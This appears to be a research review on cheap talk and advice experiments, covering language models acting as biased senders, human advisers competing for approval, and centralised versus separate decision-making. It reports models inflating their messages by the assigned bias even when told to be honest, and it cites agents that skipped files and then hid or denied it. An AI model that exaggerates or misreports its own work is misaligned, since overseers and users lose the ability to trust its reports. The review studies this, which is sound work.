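People in cheap talk games rarely send the vague ranges that theory predicts. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, they tend to add something to the hidden number and send the result. Language models do the same much more regularly.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the sender's role in the game with states from 0 to 1. Four were older or smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B). The other four (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Each prompt gave the state, the bias b and the sender's payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The researchers used five values of b and 200 states.

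The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from the collected messages which states usually led to each one, then chose the average state for the message it received. The benchmark was the most informative equilibrium at each bias. In the table, 1 means the messages fully reveal the state and 0 means they reveal nothing about it. The averages exclude Llama, which broke the format rules in 16% of its replies.

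| Bias b | Ranges in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

"Truthful" in the paper's title describes this column, and it is a generous word for what the models wrote. With no bias they reported the state exactly. With a bias they typically reported the state plus the bias, so that a model that saw 0.40 and had a b of 0.12 would say 0.52. The message is false, but anyone who knows the habit can subtract 0.12 and recover the truth. The information measure cannot tell a constant exaggeration from an honest report, because neither loses any information. (The decline to 0.82 suggests that the exaggeration was less regular at larger biases.)

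Hasani Balyani and colleagues tried three wordings of the prompt. They described both players' payoffs neutrally, told the model that its objective was to maximise its own payoff, or called it an advisor and told it that accurate and honest communication was important. The wording had a negligible effect on how much the messages revealed. It can't have had much effect on literal honesty either, at least at the smallest bias, where 99.5% of the reports, pooled across all three wordings, were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The models must therefore have inflated nearly all their reports there, even when the prompt asked for honesty.

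The four reasoning models did better when the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and the other two in 20% to 64%. The four older or smaller models practically never did. The formula is standard and probably in the training data, so the models may have recalled it. As a check, the researchers also gave the models a number of ranges that was two too high, which no equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2%.

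Using the equilibrium ranges usually increased the sender's loss. The receiver had already learned how to interpret each sender's messages, so exaggerating gained the sender nothing and vagueness only added error. At b = 0.12, the average loss is 0.014 for a sender that reveals the state and 0.050 for one that uses the equilibrium ranges. A person who reads a single message has not learned to correct for exaggeration. If the officer took 0.52 at face value, she would do exactly what the model's assigned payoff rewards.

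Even the statistical receiver misread some messages at first. After the hint about ranges, GPT-5.5 often stated the seven equilibrium ranges exactly. But the original procedure treated labels such as "Interval 7" and the endpoints of ranges as numbers on a single scale, which made it look as if the model was distinguishing only two ranges. The researchers caught the error by reading the ranges directly from the text.

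### What an assigned payoff can show

The students in Cai and Wang's experiment earned more money for scoring more points. Nothing happens to GPT-5.5 if the receiver chooses badly. Its prompt describes a sender with certain preferences, and it writes what such a sender might say. Adding b is the best reply to a receiver who believes everything, so the models may have reasoned like Cai and Wang's slightly shrewder senders. But they may also have repeated a quantity from the prompt, since the payoff-maximising version explicitly states that the sender wants an action close to ω + b.

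The results are therefore poor evidence about a model's own aims. If training had left a model with a tendency to oversell its finished work, no prompt would mention it, and the officer would not know what b to subtract. Testing this would require a goal that the model already had or that researchers had trained into it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a step in that direction, a 2024 study in which Condorelli and Furlan simulated simple learning algorithms that played the game repeatedly and adjusted to their payoffs. The messages became less informative as the bias grew. Because the payoffs shaped the algorithms through training, they were closer to interests of the algorithms' own than payoffs stated in a prompt would be.

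An assigned payoff models commercial use more realistically. A company that deploys a language model as a sales assistant tells it what to aim for, and the experiment suggests that a model may exaggerate to meet such an aim even if the same instructions ask for honesty. This is still a guess, because the researchers did not include a commercial version of the prompt, and a model might be more cautious with a customer's money than with a bare number from 0 to 1.

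The results also do not show that models would avoid strategic vagueness. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models were able to use it but not inclined to. They also point out that the strategy would have brought no advantage in this experiment, so how models behave when it is advantageous remains unknown.

### Competing advisers

The officer might get better advice by having several advisers compete. Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025), in *Project selection with biased advice*, tested this with people in all the roles. Each adviser has a project and privately learns whether it is good (worth $10) or poor (worth $2 in the basic version). The adviser reports "High" or "Low", and the decision-maker adopts one project or none. If she adopts one, she and its adviser each earn its value, and the other advisers earn nothing. If she adopts none, everyone draws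 a new project and tries again. Because she can adopt only one, the projects never have to fit together, whereas the two hospitals' decisions would.

An adviser with a poor project might admit it in the hope of having a good one next time, but he risks a rival having a good project now and ending the game. With two advisers and a 90% chance that any project is poor, an adviser who admits it stays in the game 90% of the time and then has an even chance at $10, worth $4.50 on average. If he lies, he wins 95% of the time but gets only $2. The table shows the same calculation for other versions, assuming everyone else is honest.

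| Advisers | Value of a poor project | Expected value of admitting it | Expected value of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.00 | $4.50 | $1.90 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $2.70 | $1.81 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $4.50 | $4.75 |
| 3 | $3.50 | $2.70 | $3.16 |

A third adviser makes honesty less attractive, because two rivals are more likely than one to include somebody with a good project. For poor projects worth $2, adding a third adviser lowered the share that advisers admitted to by 13 percentage points in the first experiment, where 277 people did the task once. It lowered the share by 21 points in the second, where 154 advisers did the task ten times with changing partners. For poor projects worth $3.50, a third adviser lowered the share by 24 points in the second experiment, but in the first the share was 7 points higher with a third adviser.

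When lying was profitable, advisers were again more honest than theory predicts, admitting to 40% to 50% of poor projects rather than none. When it was not, they admitted to 70% to 80%, although theory predicts complete honesty. Honesty declined slowly over the ten tasks. Advisers who expected their rivals to lie responded most strongly to the payoffs, which makes sense because waiting for a better project is of little use if a rival is about to win with a false claim. They also expected far more lying than there was.

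Even when advisers are usually honest about poor projects, their claims that a project is good can be unreliable. If 90% of projects are poor and advisers admit to 70% of those, then 100 reports will include 10 true claims of a good project and 27 false ones. A report of "High" is therefore right only 27% of the time (10 of 37). This is why making good projects rarer did not improve choices, even though it made advisers more honest.

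In Cai and Wang's experiment, with one sender and a known gap in interests, behaviour stayed much the same over 31 rounds. It may be less stable when senders compete and their motives are hidden. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders advised one receiver who did not know what either of them wanted. Both senders exaggerated consistently, and did so more as the experiment went on. The officer's position is closer to that receiver's, because she doesn't know what her AI system's training has rewarded.

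Slightly more than half of the decision-makers in the study by Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues adopted the first project that an adviser called "High". Another 20% to 25% rejected every project for at least one round before accepting one called "High". A smaller group, 11% to 14%, compared the advisers while waiting. They rejected every project until one adviser had reported "Low" and the other had kept reporting "High", and then accepted a "High" from the adviser who had reported "Low". Waiting carried no penalty in this game, and an adviser who recognized this tactic could have earned their trust by occasionally reporting "Low".

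## One central decision-maker or two separate ones

In the project game, the decision-maker adopted one adviser's project and could ignore the others. Head office in the hospital group has to make two decisions that fit both each other and the two contracts. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) analyses when a head office can be expected to make better use of reports that nobody can check, and when the hospitals would do better to decide separately. In *Communication and behavior in organizations* (2019), Evdokimov and Garfagnini had students play a version of the model for money, so all the reporters were people rather than AI systems.

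### The model

Suppose each hospital has to choose how much of its purchasing to move to a rival supplier, on a scale from −1 (none) to 1 (all of it). Its existing contract makes one point on the scale best for it. The hospital's manager knows that point, written θ, because she has read the contract. To everyone else all points are equally likely, and one hospital's point says nothing about the other's. If hospital 1 chooses d₁ and hospital 2 chooses d₂, hospital 1 loses

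(1 − γ)(d₁ − θ₁)² + γ(d₁ − d₂)²

and hospital 2 loses the matching amount. The first term is the cost of misfitting the contract (adaptation) and the second is the cost of misfitting the other hospital (coordination). The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much coordination matters. Each manager cares only about her own hospital's loss, and head office cares about the total.

A head office that wants the smallest total loss should base each decision on both reports. Its best choice for hospital 1 is

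d₁ = [(1 + γ) × (estimate of θ₁) + 2γ × (estimate of θ₂)] / (1 + 3γ).

When γ is 0.25, the weights are 0.71 on hospital 1's own fact and 0.29 on hospital 2's. When γ is 0.75, they are 0.54 and 0.46, so the two decisions are almost the same.

A manager who decides for herself should give her own fact a weight of 1 − γ and the decision she expects from her colleague a weight of γ. To predict his decision, she needs his report and some knowledge of what he believes about her, because he is trying to predict her decision too. At γ = 0.25, the resulting weights are 0.75 on her own fact, 0.05 on what her colleague thinks that fact is, and 0.20 on his fact as she understands it.

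### Why the managers exaggerate

Suppose a manager's fact is 0.4 and γ is 0.25. She knows nothing about the other hospital, so her best guess for its fact is 0. If she tells head office the truth and it believes her, she can expect it to choose 0.29 for her hospital and 0.11 for the other. She would prefer less of a compromise, and would do best if head office believed her fact was 0.5, because it would then choose 0.36 and 0.14.

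If she instead reports to a colleague who makes his own decision, she controls hers and wants to move his closer to it. He gives her report a weight of only 0.20, so to bring his decision to 0.4 she would need him to believe that her fact was 2.0, which is outside the scale.

In general, a manager would like head office to believe 1 + γ times the truth and her colleague to believe 1 + 1/γ times the truth. When γ rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the first multiple rises from 1.25 to 1.75 and the second falls from 5 to 2.33. So a greater need for coordination worsens reports to head office and improves reports between colleagues. As coordination becomes more important, head office pays less attention to each hospital's circumstances, so managers overstate them more. A colleague becomes more willing to move towards her, so she has less need to overstate. Both multiples equal 2 when coordination is all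 that matters, and until then reports to head office are more informative.

Like Crawford and Sobel's consultant, a manager can credibly report only a range. But the consultant always wanted 100 licences too many, while a manager whose fact is 0 has no reason to exaggerate. The ranges are therefore tiny near 0 and widen towards the ends of the scale.

### Which arrangement should do better

Managers who decide for themselves can better fit their own contracts, while head office can better make the decisions match. Alonso and colleagues show that separate decisions beat central ones, however important coordination is, as long as each manager gives her own hospital no more than 17/28 of the weight (about 61%) and the other hospital the rest. Managers who care this much about each other's results coordinate willingly and report to each other fairly honestly, whereas head office has to work with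 reports that get worse as γ rises.

When managers care only about their own hospitals, as in the experiment, separate decisions are better only when γ is below about 0.16, by my arithmetic from the model's formulas. Above that, deciding at head office is slightly better. In the experiment's units, the expected loss for two hospitals is 0.66 points under head office and 0.69 with separate decisions when γ is 0.25, and 0.35 compared with 0.37 when γ is 0.75.

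The theory also depends on timing. If one hospital decides first, it fits its own contract more closely, knowing that the other will have to adjust, which strengthens the case for letting head office decide. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) later described conditions in which a central decision-maker is better even at adapting to local facts, although the managers know those facts better and have almost no conflict of interest.

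Alonso and colleagues offer General Motors in the 1920s as informal support for their model. Its president, Alfred Sloan, left decisions to the divisions and set up committees where their engineers could exchange information. He also paid managers partly on the whole company's profit, and thought this bonus plan had done almost as much as the committees to make the arrangement work. This fits the model's emphasis on shared interests, but one example can't show that the model explains the company's success.

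### The experiment

Evdokimov and Garfagnini recruited 238 undergraduates at a university in Mexico City. Each took part in one of four treatments, which combined a central or a distributed decision with a γ of 0.25 or 0.75. The neutral instructions gave each sender a "number" and did not mention managers or companies.

In every round, two players each privately saw a number between −1 and 1 and typed a message, also a number in that range. In the distributed treatments they exchanged messages and each made one decision, while in the centralised treatments they sent their messages to a third player, who made both decisions. When coordination mattered little, a sender lost 3 × (decision − own number)² + (gap between decisions)² points. When it mattered a lot, the 3 multiplied the second term instead. The third player lost the average of what the other two lost. Everyone began with 210 pesos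 and lost 3 pesos per point. There were 15 rounds, with new partners and roles in each.

After the decisions, players also guessed the numbers they had not seen, and lost points based on the square of their error. These guesses let Evdokimov and Garfagnini separate how much a player learned from a message from how well the player used it, which an ordinary cheap talk experiment does not do. If a player guesses well but decides badly, the player understood the message but used it badly.

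### How much the reports conveyed

The table shows the average squared error of the guesses, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from always guessing 0 regardless of the message. The last two columns come from the *Supplement to “Communication and behavior in organizations”* (2019), and I calculated the predictions from its formulas.

| | Predicted | Observed | Without missing minus signs | Without any change of sign |
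|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, coordination matters little | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Central, coordination matters little | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Separate, coordination matters a lot | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Central, coordination matters a lot | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Typing mistakes probably explain much of the gap between the first two columns. If a sender with −0.7 forgets the minus sign and the receiver believes him, the message scores 5.88, and one such mistake in every twenty messages adds 0.29 to the average. Excluding apparent dropped minus signs brings the results close to the predictions. Excluding every change of sign brings them below the predictions in all four treatments, which would mean that people revealed more than theory expects, as they did for Cai and Wang. But this last column overstates how much senders revealed, because it also excludes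 deliberate lies about the sign.

When coordination mattered little, reports to the centre were more informative than reports between equals in every column. The more distinctive prediction, about what happens as coordination becomes more important, had less support. Reports to the centre did get worse (0.18 to 0.40), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Reports between equals got better (0.43 to 0.22), but the improvement disappears in the last column and also when the errors aren't squared. The improvement seems to have come from a few very bad guesses.

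Most of the messages were true. The average participant sent a false number 28% to 42% of the time, depending on the treatment, and 75 of the 238 participants never did.

### How people used the reports

Evdokimov and Garfagnini estimated how much weight people gave each piece of information in their decisions. The table compares these weights with the ones from the model's formulas.

| | Coordination matters little: model / actual | Coordination matters a lot: model / actual |
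|---|---|---|
| **Central decision-maker** | | |
| Number reported by the party concerned | 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.54 / 0.66 |
| Number reported by the other party | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.46 / 0.34 |
| **Separate deciders** | | |
| Own number | 0.75 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.22 |
| What the other party believes it is | 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.32 / 0.22 |
| Number reported by the other party | 0.20 / 0.35 | 0.43 / 0.56 |

Suppose the two hospitals report 0.8 and −0.4, both reports are true, and coordination matters little. Head office should choose 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × (−0.4), or 0.46 after rounding, for the first hospital, and −0.06 for the second. With the weights people used, it chooses 0.74 and −0.34. Each decision is close to that hospital's report, but the gap between the two decisions roughly doubles, from about 0.5 to 1.1. Together, the hospitals lose 2.4 points instead of 1.2.

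A central decision-maker is meant to prevent that gap, but in the experiment she mostly turned each hospital's report directly into the decision for that hospital. Her mistake was letting each report affect only one decision when it should have affected both, rather than distrusting the reports.

The separate deciders made the opposite mistake. Given the same two facts, they would choose 0.56 and −0.16 under the model, but the weights they used give 0.38 and 0.02. They moved well away from what they knew for certain, towards a colleague whose report they could not check. This can't have been a sensible adjustment to each other's habits, because when a colleague behaves like the average participant, the best weight on his report is 0.16, lower than the model's 0.20.

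So the usual expectation about the two arrangements failed. The next table gives the average squared gap between the two decisions and the average squared misfit between a decision and the number it was meant to suit. (The predictions are again worked out from the formulas.)

| | Gap: predicted / observed | Misfit: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, coordination matters little | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.22 |
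| Central, coordination matters little | 0.11 / 0.52 | 0.07 / 0.08 |
| Separate, coordination matters a lot | 0.02 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.34 |
| Central, coordination matters a lot | 0.003 / 0.26 | 0.17 / 0.28 |

When coordination mattered little, the central decision-makers coordinated worse than the separate ones and adapted better, the reverse of what theory and common sense suggest. When coordination mattered a lot, the two arrangements did not clearly differ on either measure.

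The averages hide large differences between people. Evdokimov and Garfagnini also estimated the γ that would explain each participant's decisions. Among separate deciders in the low-coordination treatment, the median was 0.28, very close to the true 0.25, so a minority who cared far too much about matching their partner must have pulled the average up. This group's estimated γ also fell from about 0.66 in the first round to 0.37 in the last, when it was no longer clearly different from 0.25. For central decision-makers in the same treatment, the median was 0.004. The typical one ignored coordination and showed no sign of learning to consider it. I would therefore trust the finding that central decision-makers care too little about coordination more than the finding that separate deciders care too much, at least where coordination matters little.

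### Where the losses came from

The average pair lost 1.90 points per round, 1.39 more than it would have lost under the model's best equilibrium (0.51). To break down this difference, Evdokimov and Garfagnini calculated what each pair would have lost if the decision-makers had kept their own guesses, accurate or not, but put them into the correct formula. By this calculation, 1.31 points (94%) came from how people used their guesses and 0.08 points (6%) from errors in the guesses themselves.

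The 6% is an average over the four treatments, but poor communication accounts for about 20% of the extra loss at the centre when coordination mattered little. The 6% also leaves out the vagueness that the model already expects from self-interested senders, though more honest senders would hardly have helped in this game. By my arithmetic, a head office that knew both numbers exactly would have lost only 0.09 fewer points at the lower γ and 0.04 fewer at the higher one.

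The 94% reflects every departure from the formula, including typing errors and decisions that followed no rule, as well as the skewed weights in the table above. One can roughly estimate the loss from the skewed weights alone by supposing that everyone guessed correctly and used the average weights.

| | Extra loss from how people used what they believed | Of which the average skew would explain |
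|---|---|---|
| Separate, coordination matters little | 1.27 | none |
| Central, coordination matters little | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Separate, coordination matters a lot | 1.61 | 0.14 |
| Central, coordination matters a lot | 1.62 | 0.24 |

The skew accounts for most of the damage only in the second row. In the first row it would have done no harm, because selfish managers coordinate too little for the good of the pair, and giving extra weight to each other's reports makes up for that. (In the example, the two hospitals lose 1.3 points with choices of 0.38 and 0.02, and 1.4 with the model's 0.56 and −0.16.) Most of the loss in the other rows must have come from inconsistency, with different people using the same information in different ways and the same person using it differently from one round to the next. The receivers in Cai and Wang's game also lost money by reading the same message differently.

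When coordination mattered little, pairs lost 1.50 points under a central decision-maker and 1.96 with two separate ones, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. When coordination mattered a lot, they lost 2.11 and 2.03 points respectively, which is almost no difference. Central decision-makers may have done better in the first case only because ignoring coordination loses few points when coordination matters little.

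### When everyone knows the facts

In both mistakes, people gave too much weight to the part of the problem they were unsure about. A manager who decides for herself knows her own number but can't be sure of the other decision. Head office controls both decisions but can't be sure of the numbers.

To test whether uncertainty was the cause, Evdokimov and Garfagnini ran the game again with 60 participants who could see both numbers before deciding. They used only the version in which coordination matters a lot. People still sent messages, though the messages could no longer tell anyone anything new. The γ that best fitted the separate decisions fell from 0.94 in the original game to 0.77, and the γ for the central decisions rose from 0.36 to 0.69. Neither new value differs reliably from the correct value of 0.75.

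The skew therefore disappeared on average, but individual behaviour did not become correct. The median central decision-maker now acted as if γ were 1, choosing the same number for both parties, so others must have coordinated too little for the average to come out right. There were only two sessions of each kind, and nobody ran the full-information game with a low γ, where central decision-makers had made their largest errors. Some people might have kept copying each report into the matching decision even when they could see the true numbers, because that rule is easy to follow.

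### Why uncertainty might have this effect

Risk aversion pushes decisions in the right direction, but in the paper's simulations, reasonable levels of it explain only 4% to 17% of the missing coordination when one person decides. Concern for the other players doesn't explain the results either. The central decision-maker's pay already depended equally on both parties, and any generosity between separate decision-makers should have persisted when everyone could see the numbers.

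Evdokimov and Garfagnini prefer an explanation based on ambiguity, which in economics means uncertainty to which a person cannot attach probabilities. A receiver who reads "0.8" does not know what rule the sender used to produce it. The sender may have reported honestly, added a little, or mistyped. Some people respond by guarding against the worst case. For a head office, the worst case is that the hospitals' true positions are further apart than they seem, and it can protect itself by keeping the decisions further apart too. In simulations that add this caution to a moderate dislike of risk, the model explains 16% to 50% of the missing coordination. This is an improvement, but it requires an extreme form of caution and still leaves at least half the effect unexplained.

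Some theory supports the idea. Kellner and Le Quement (2017) showed that in a standard game with one sender and one receiver, both can gain if the sender makes his messages deliberately ambiguous, because a cautious receiver then chooses something closer to what the sender wants. Nobody had solved the two-hospital model with such messages, so Evdokimov and Garfagnini offered the connection as a conjecture.

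In *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) tested whether people respond to ambiguity this way. A computer drew a number from 0 to 100 and showed participants a symbol, from which they had to guess the number. One symbol always meant "below 50". Two others stood for a lower and an upper part of the range above 50, say 50 to 86 and 86 to 100, but which was which depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with unknown contents. After either of these two symbols, someone who thinks both colours equally likely should guess 75, while someone who guards against the worst case should guess 80, because that is equally safe whichever range the symbol stands for.

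The ambiguous symbols shifted guesses in the predicted direction among participants who were good at updating their beliefs. Among those who disliked ambiguity, part of the shift came from the wish to protect themselves. Anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, had an effect of similar size. The mechanism therefore exists, but this experiment doesn't show whether it operated in the two-party game, because the computer had no stake in the outcome and participants made only one decision.

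An anonymous referee suggested a simpler explanation to Evdokimov and Garfagnini, that people were returning a favour. A sender who reveals his number has given the receiver something useful, and the receiver may reward him by doing what he seems to want. This would explain both mistakes, because a grateful head office would give each hospital what it wants and a grateful colleague would move towards the other's number. It also fits the full-information result, because a receiver who learns nothing new from a message has no favour to return. That experiment therefore can't distinguish gratitude from ambiguity, and Evdokimov and Garfagnini did not run one that could.

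An experiment could test whether caution or gratitude causes the mistake by replacing the senders with a computer that reports the numbers according to an unknown rule. The messages would still be ambiguous, but there would be nobody to feel grateful to. The result would also help predict how people use reports from AI systems. If caution about unclear messages is the cause, a head office that reads reports from two AI systems should make the same mistake, and perhaps a worse one, since it knows even less about how the systems produce their reports. If gratitude is the cause, the mistake might disappear, unless people also feel indebted to software.

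### Human senders and a small experiment

A limited search found no version of this game with AI systems as the reporters, and no replication with people. The closest work is the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, but it had one sender, one decision and no human receiver, so it provides no evidence about the mistakes people made in this game. It does suggest that AI senders may behave differently from the students, who mostly told the truth and occasionally lied or mistyped. The models exaggerated by a nearly constant amount, which a head office could more easily learn to correct.

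Even for people, the evidence is limited, despite the 238 participants and thousands of decisions. Players in the same session met repeatedly and could pick up each other's habits, so the safest unit to count is the session, and each treatment had only three or four sessions. Standard errors based on so few groups tend to be too small, so the borderline differences in earnings may not hold up. The large differences in the weights should, since they also appear when Evdokimov and Garfagnini allow for repeated decisions by the same person or use the messages in place of the guesses.

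The participants also changed partners and roles every round and could send only one number. A real head office hears from the same hospitals for years and can ask them why they reported 0.8. Evdokimov and Garfagnini call Brandts and Cooper's study the closest to their own, but its players had different information and played a different game.

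## Conversation instead of a single message

The students in Mexico City could send only one number, and nobody could ask them about it, but people in most workplaces can talk. In *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination* (Brandts and Cooper, 2025), students played a game in which all the players were people. They communicated through either restricted messages or free conversation, and either a manager decided for two parties or the parties decided for themselves.

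### The game

Suppose two hospitals each have to adopt one of five ordering systems, numbered 1 to 5, and lose heavily if they choose different ones. Hospital 1 always likes system 5 best, and hospital 2 always likes system 1 best. One of the five, g, also suits this year's work best. Both hospitals know which it is, but to head office all five are equally likely. If the hospitals adopt a₁ and a₂, hospital 1 earns

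54 − 14|a₁ − a₂| − 7|a₁ − 5| − 4|a₁ − g|

and hospital 2 earns

54 − 14|a₁ − a₂| − 7|a₂ − 1| − 4|a₂ − g|.

Head office earns the sum of the two hospitals' points. When g is 1 and both hospitals adopt system 1, hospital 1 earns 26 points and hospital 2 earns 54, so head office earns 80. If both adopt system 3 instead, they earn 32 each and head office earns 64.

In theory, head office can learn nothing from the hospitals. If it moves both one step towards system 5, hospital 1 gains 7 points and loses at most 4, so hospital 1 wants system 5 whatever g is. For the same reason, hospital 2 always wants system 1. Each should therefore claim that its own favourite suits the work best, and head office should ignore them and choose system 3. If the hospitals decide for themselves, nobody has to report g, but they have to agree on a system.

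The paper calls the two parties agents. An early version, Cooper and Brandts's *Truth Be Told* (2018), called them divisions, which is clearer here because they were people. The 567 participants, all students at the University of Valencia, played 18 rounds in groups of three, with the same partners and roles throughout. After each round everyone saw g and the decisions, so a manager could find out whether a division had lied.

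### Who decides, and how they talk

With restricted messages, if the manager decided, the divisions reported a number from 1 to 5 to the manager. If the divisions decided, they exchanged proposals by clicking buttons, or the manager sent them a recommendation. In the chat versions, they had two minutes to write whatever they liked. The table covers the last nine rounds, and its third column leaves out rounds in which g was 3.

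| Who decides, and how they communicate | Both parties get the same option | Both get the best option | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions, no messages | 70% | 13% | 61.4 |
| Divisions, restricted proposals | 78% | 31% | 65.7 |
| Divisions, restricted advice from the manager | 70% | 30% | 64.4 |
| Manager, restricted reports | 100% | 36% | 71.7 |
| Divisions, chat with each other | 98% | 36% | 72.2 |
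| Divisions, chat that includes the manager | 91% | 45% | 71.6 |
| Manager, chat among all three | 100% | 51% | 75.2 |

A group that always chose option 3 would have earned about 71 points. Only groups that could chat and had a manager who decided did reliably better than that, and they achieved 44% of the gain possible from fully using the divisions' information. When the manager could only advise in the chat, results varied widely between groups. Four of these 27 groups earned the maximum of 80 points in every round, as many as when the manager decided, but five of the nine worst chat groups also had a manager who could only advise. The difference in average points between the two arrangements could therefore be due to chance.

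Managers who received restricted reports did badly partly because they misused them. When both divisions named the same number, it was right 98% of the time, since divisions with opposite interests were unlikely to settle on the same lie. Managers still chose something else in 18% of those cases. When each division named its own favourite, option 3 was the best choice, but only 35% of managers chose it. Over all 18 rounds, managers earned 70.8 points, but would have earned 73.1 if they had followed matching reports and otherwise chosen option 3.

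### Silence instead of lies

After the main experiment, Brandts and Cooper added an arrangement with more buttons to find out which feature of the chat mattered. The paper's 2022 version gives the share of divisions that told the truth or lied about g in the last nine rounds when the manager decided. The third row follows from the first two.

| | Restricted reports | More buttons | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
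| True report | 58% | 64% | 48% |
| False report | 42% | 29% | 1% |
| No report | not possible | 8% | 51% |
| Total points | 71.7 | 71.3 | 75.2 |

Chat nearly eliminated lies, but it did not make individual divisions more likely to report the truth. About half of them reported nothing in a given round. This did little harm because both divisions knew the same fact, so one honest report was enough. In the hospital group with two different contracts, head office would not learn what a hospital knew if that hospital stayed silent.

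Divisions do not seem to have kept quiet to hide bad news, since they reported the truth about 47% of the time both when it suited them best and when it suited them least. With restricted reports, the figures were 88% and 25%. Most of the silent divisions had little to add, either because the other division had already told the truth or because the group was going to choose option 3 anyway.

A division could still steer the manager without saying anything false, for instance by arguing that option 3 was fair. Someone suggested option 3 in 61% of the chats. Even when at least one division had told the truth and the best option was not 3, managers chose the best option only 52% of the time. So the remaining losses came largely from how managers used good information, as in the two-party game with a single message.

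### Which part of the chat mattered

In a chat, a division that wants to lie has to word the lie itself. The manager can ask questions, and the other division can follow the conversation and object. The arrangement with more buttons removed the free wording but kept limited versions of the questions and objections. For 45 seconds, managers could click to ask what g was or to ask for the truth. Divisions could report a number, insist that they were telling the truth, say that the other division was lying or telling the truth, or stay silent. They could see each other's messages.

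These features account for about a third of the drop in lying. Accusations from the other division did little to reduce it. The other division responded to 79% of false initial reports with an accusation of lying, but none of the accused divisions corrected its report, and most repeated the lie. Accused divisions lied slightly less often in the next round than liars who weren't accused, but the difference could be due to chance.

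The manager got a true and uncontradicted report in 61% of the rounds in which she asked for the truth beforehand, and in 44% of the others. Asking what g was made no difference. But requests can't explain the honesty in the chats, because managers there asked for a report in only 19% of rounds and almost never asked for the truth.

The remaining explanation is free conversation itself. Brandts and Cooper suggest that it may let people express things no button conveys, or make the three players feel closer to one another. Their design can't separate these two explanations, or show what effect probing questions such as "why do you say 4?" would have, because there was no button for them. The chats lasted two minutes rather than 45 seconds, and the extra time may have mattered too.

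The size of the effect may depend on the setting. The players kept the same partners for 18 rounds. The researchers also tested restricted reports between changing partners, but not chat. Free-form messages don't always have such a strong effect. In a 2009 experiment by Lundquist and colleagues, such messages reduced lying, but 40% of the messages were still lies.

### Choosing between two rivals

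In *What makes communication informative?*, Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal describe an experiment in which conversation helped even though many people kept lying. A receiver had to choose one of two senders, each with a "quality" between 0 and 50. Both senders knew both qualities, and the receiver knew neither. The receiver earned an amount equal to the chosen sender's quality. The chosen sender earned 50 and the other earned nothing.

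The 225 participants, mostly students in Istanbul, played five rounds. No two of them met twice, and receivers didn't learn how their choices turned out. Depending on the session, each sender reported his own quality as a single number, wrote one message of up to 500 characters, or chatted privately with the receiver for three and a half minutes.

| | One number | One written message | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
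| Receiver chose the better sender | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| Sender gave exact figures for both qualities | not possible | 48% | 89% |
| Better sender's exact claim about himself was true | 34% | 91% | 92% |
| Worse sender's exact claim about himself was true | 11% | 7% | 15% |
| Sender said he was the worse one | not possible | 0% | 6% |

Receivers who read one free-form message did no better than a coin toss, so natural language alone was not enough. Receivers chose better when they could reply. Anbarci and colleagues attribute the improvement to senders giving exact figures and not contradicting each other about who was better. The senders did not contradict each other in 26 of the 125 pairs of conversations, and receivers chose correctly after 22 of those. In 12 of the 26 pairs, both senders gave exact figures for both qualities, so one of them must have conceded that he was worse. Receivers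 chose correctly after 11 of these 12.

This seems to explain only part of the improvement. Single written messages were consistent about as often (29 pairs out of 125), though they were less precise. Receivers made 18 more correct choices with chat than with single messages, and 13 of those came from cases where the senders contradicted each other. In those cases, receivers were right 59% of the time with chat and 47% with single messages. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, receivers must have picked up some other clue about whom to believe.

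Almost nobody lied in the chats in the Valencia experiment, but in the Istanbul experiment 85% of the worse senders' exact claims about themselves were exaggerations. The Istanbul senders had nothing to gain from each other, and Anbarci and colleagues suspect that people in that position see lying as something like bluffing in poker. The senders also talked to the receiver in private and never met her again. Any of these differences could matter, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which did.

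Earlier studies of questioning also had mixed results. Belot and van de Ven found in 2017 that letting buyers question sellers did not help them detect deception. In a 2015 study by von Hippel and colleagues, people tried to identify a saboteur in their group. They succeeded about two-thirds of the time without face-to-face questioning and 70% of the time with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The wording of a question can matter, though. Minson and colleagues reported in 2018 that more people admitted to bad behaviour at work when the question was worded as if they had done it ("You have occasionally gossiped about a co-worker, right?") than when it was worded as if they hadn't.

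### Questioning an AI system

Probably none of this carries over to AI systems. The result in Valencia depended on people's reluctance to lie to someone they were talking to, and a language model may have no such reluctance. Models' self-reports are also usually free-form text already, and that did not make them reliable in the study by Smyth and colleagues. The agents in that study wrote their final messages in their own words, and most of those that had skipped files still hid or denied it.

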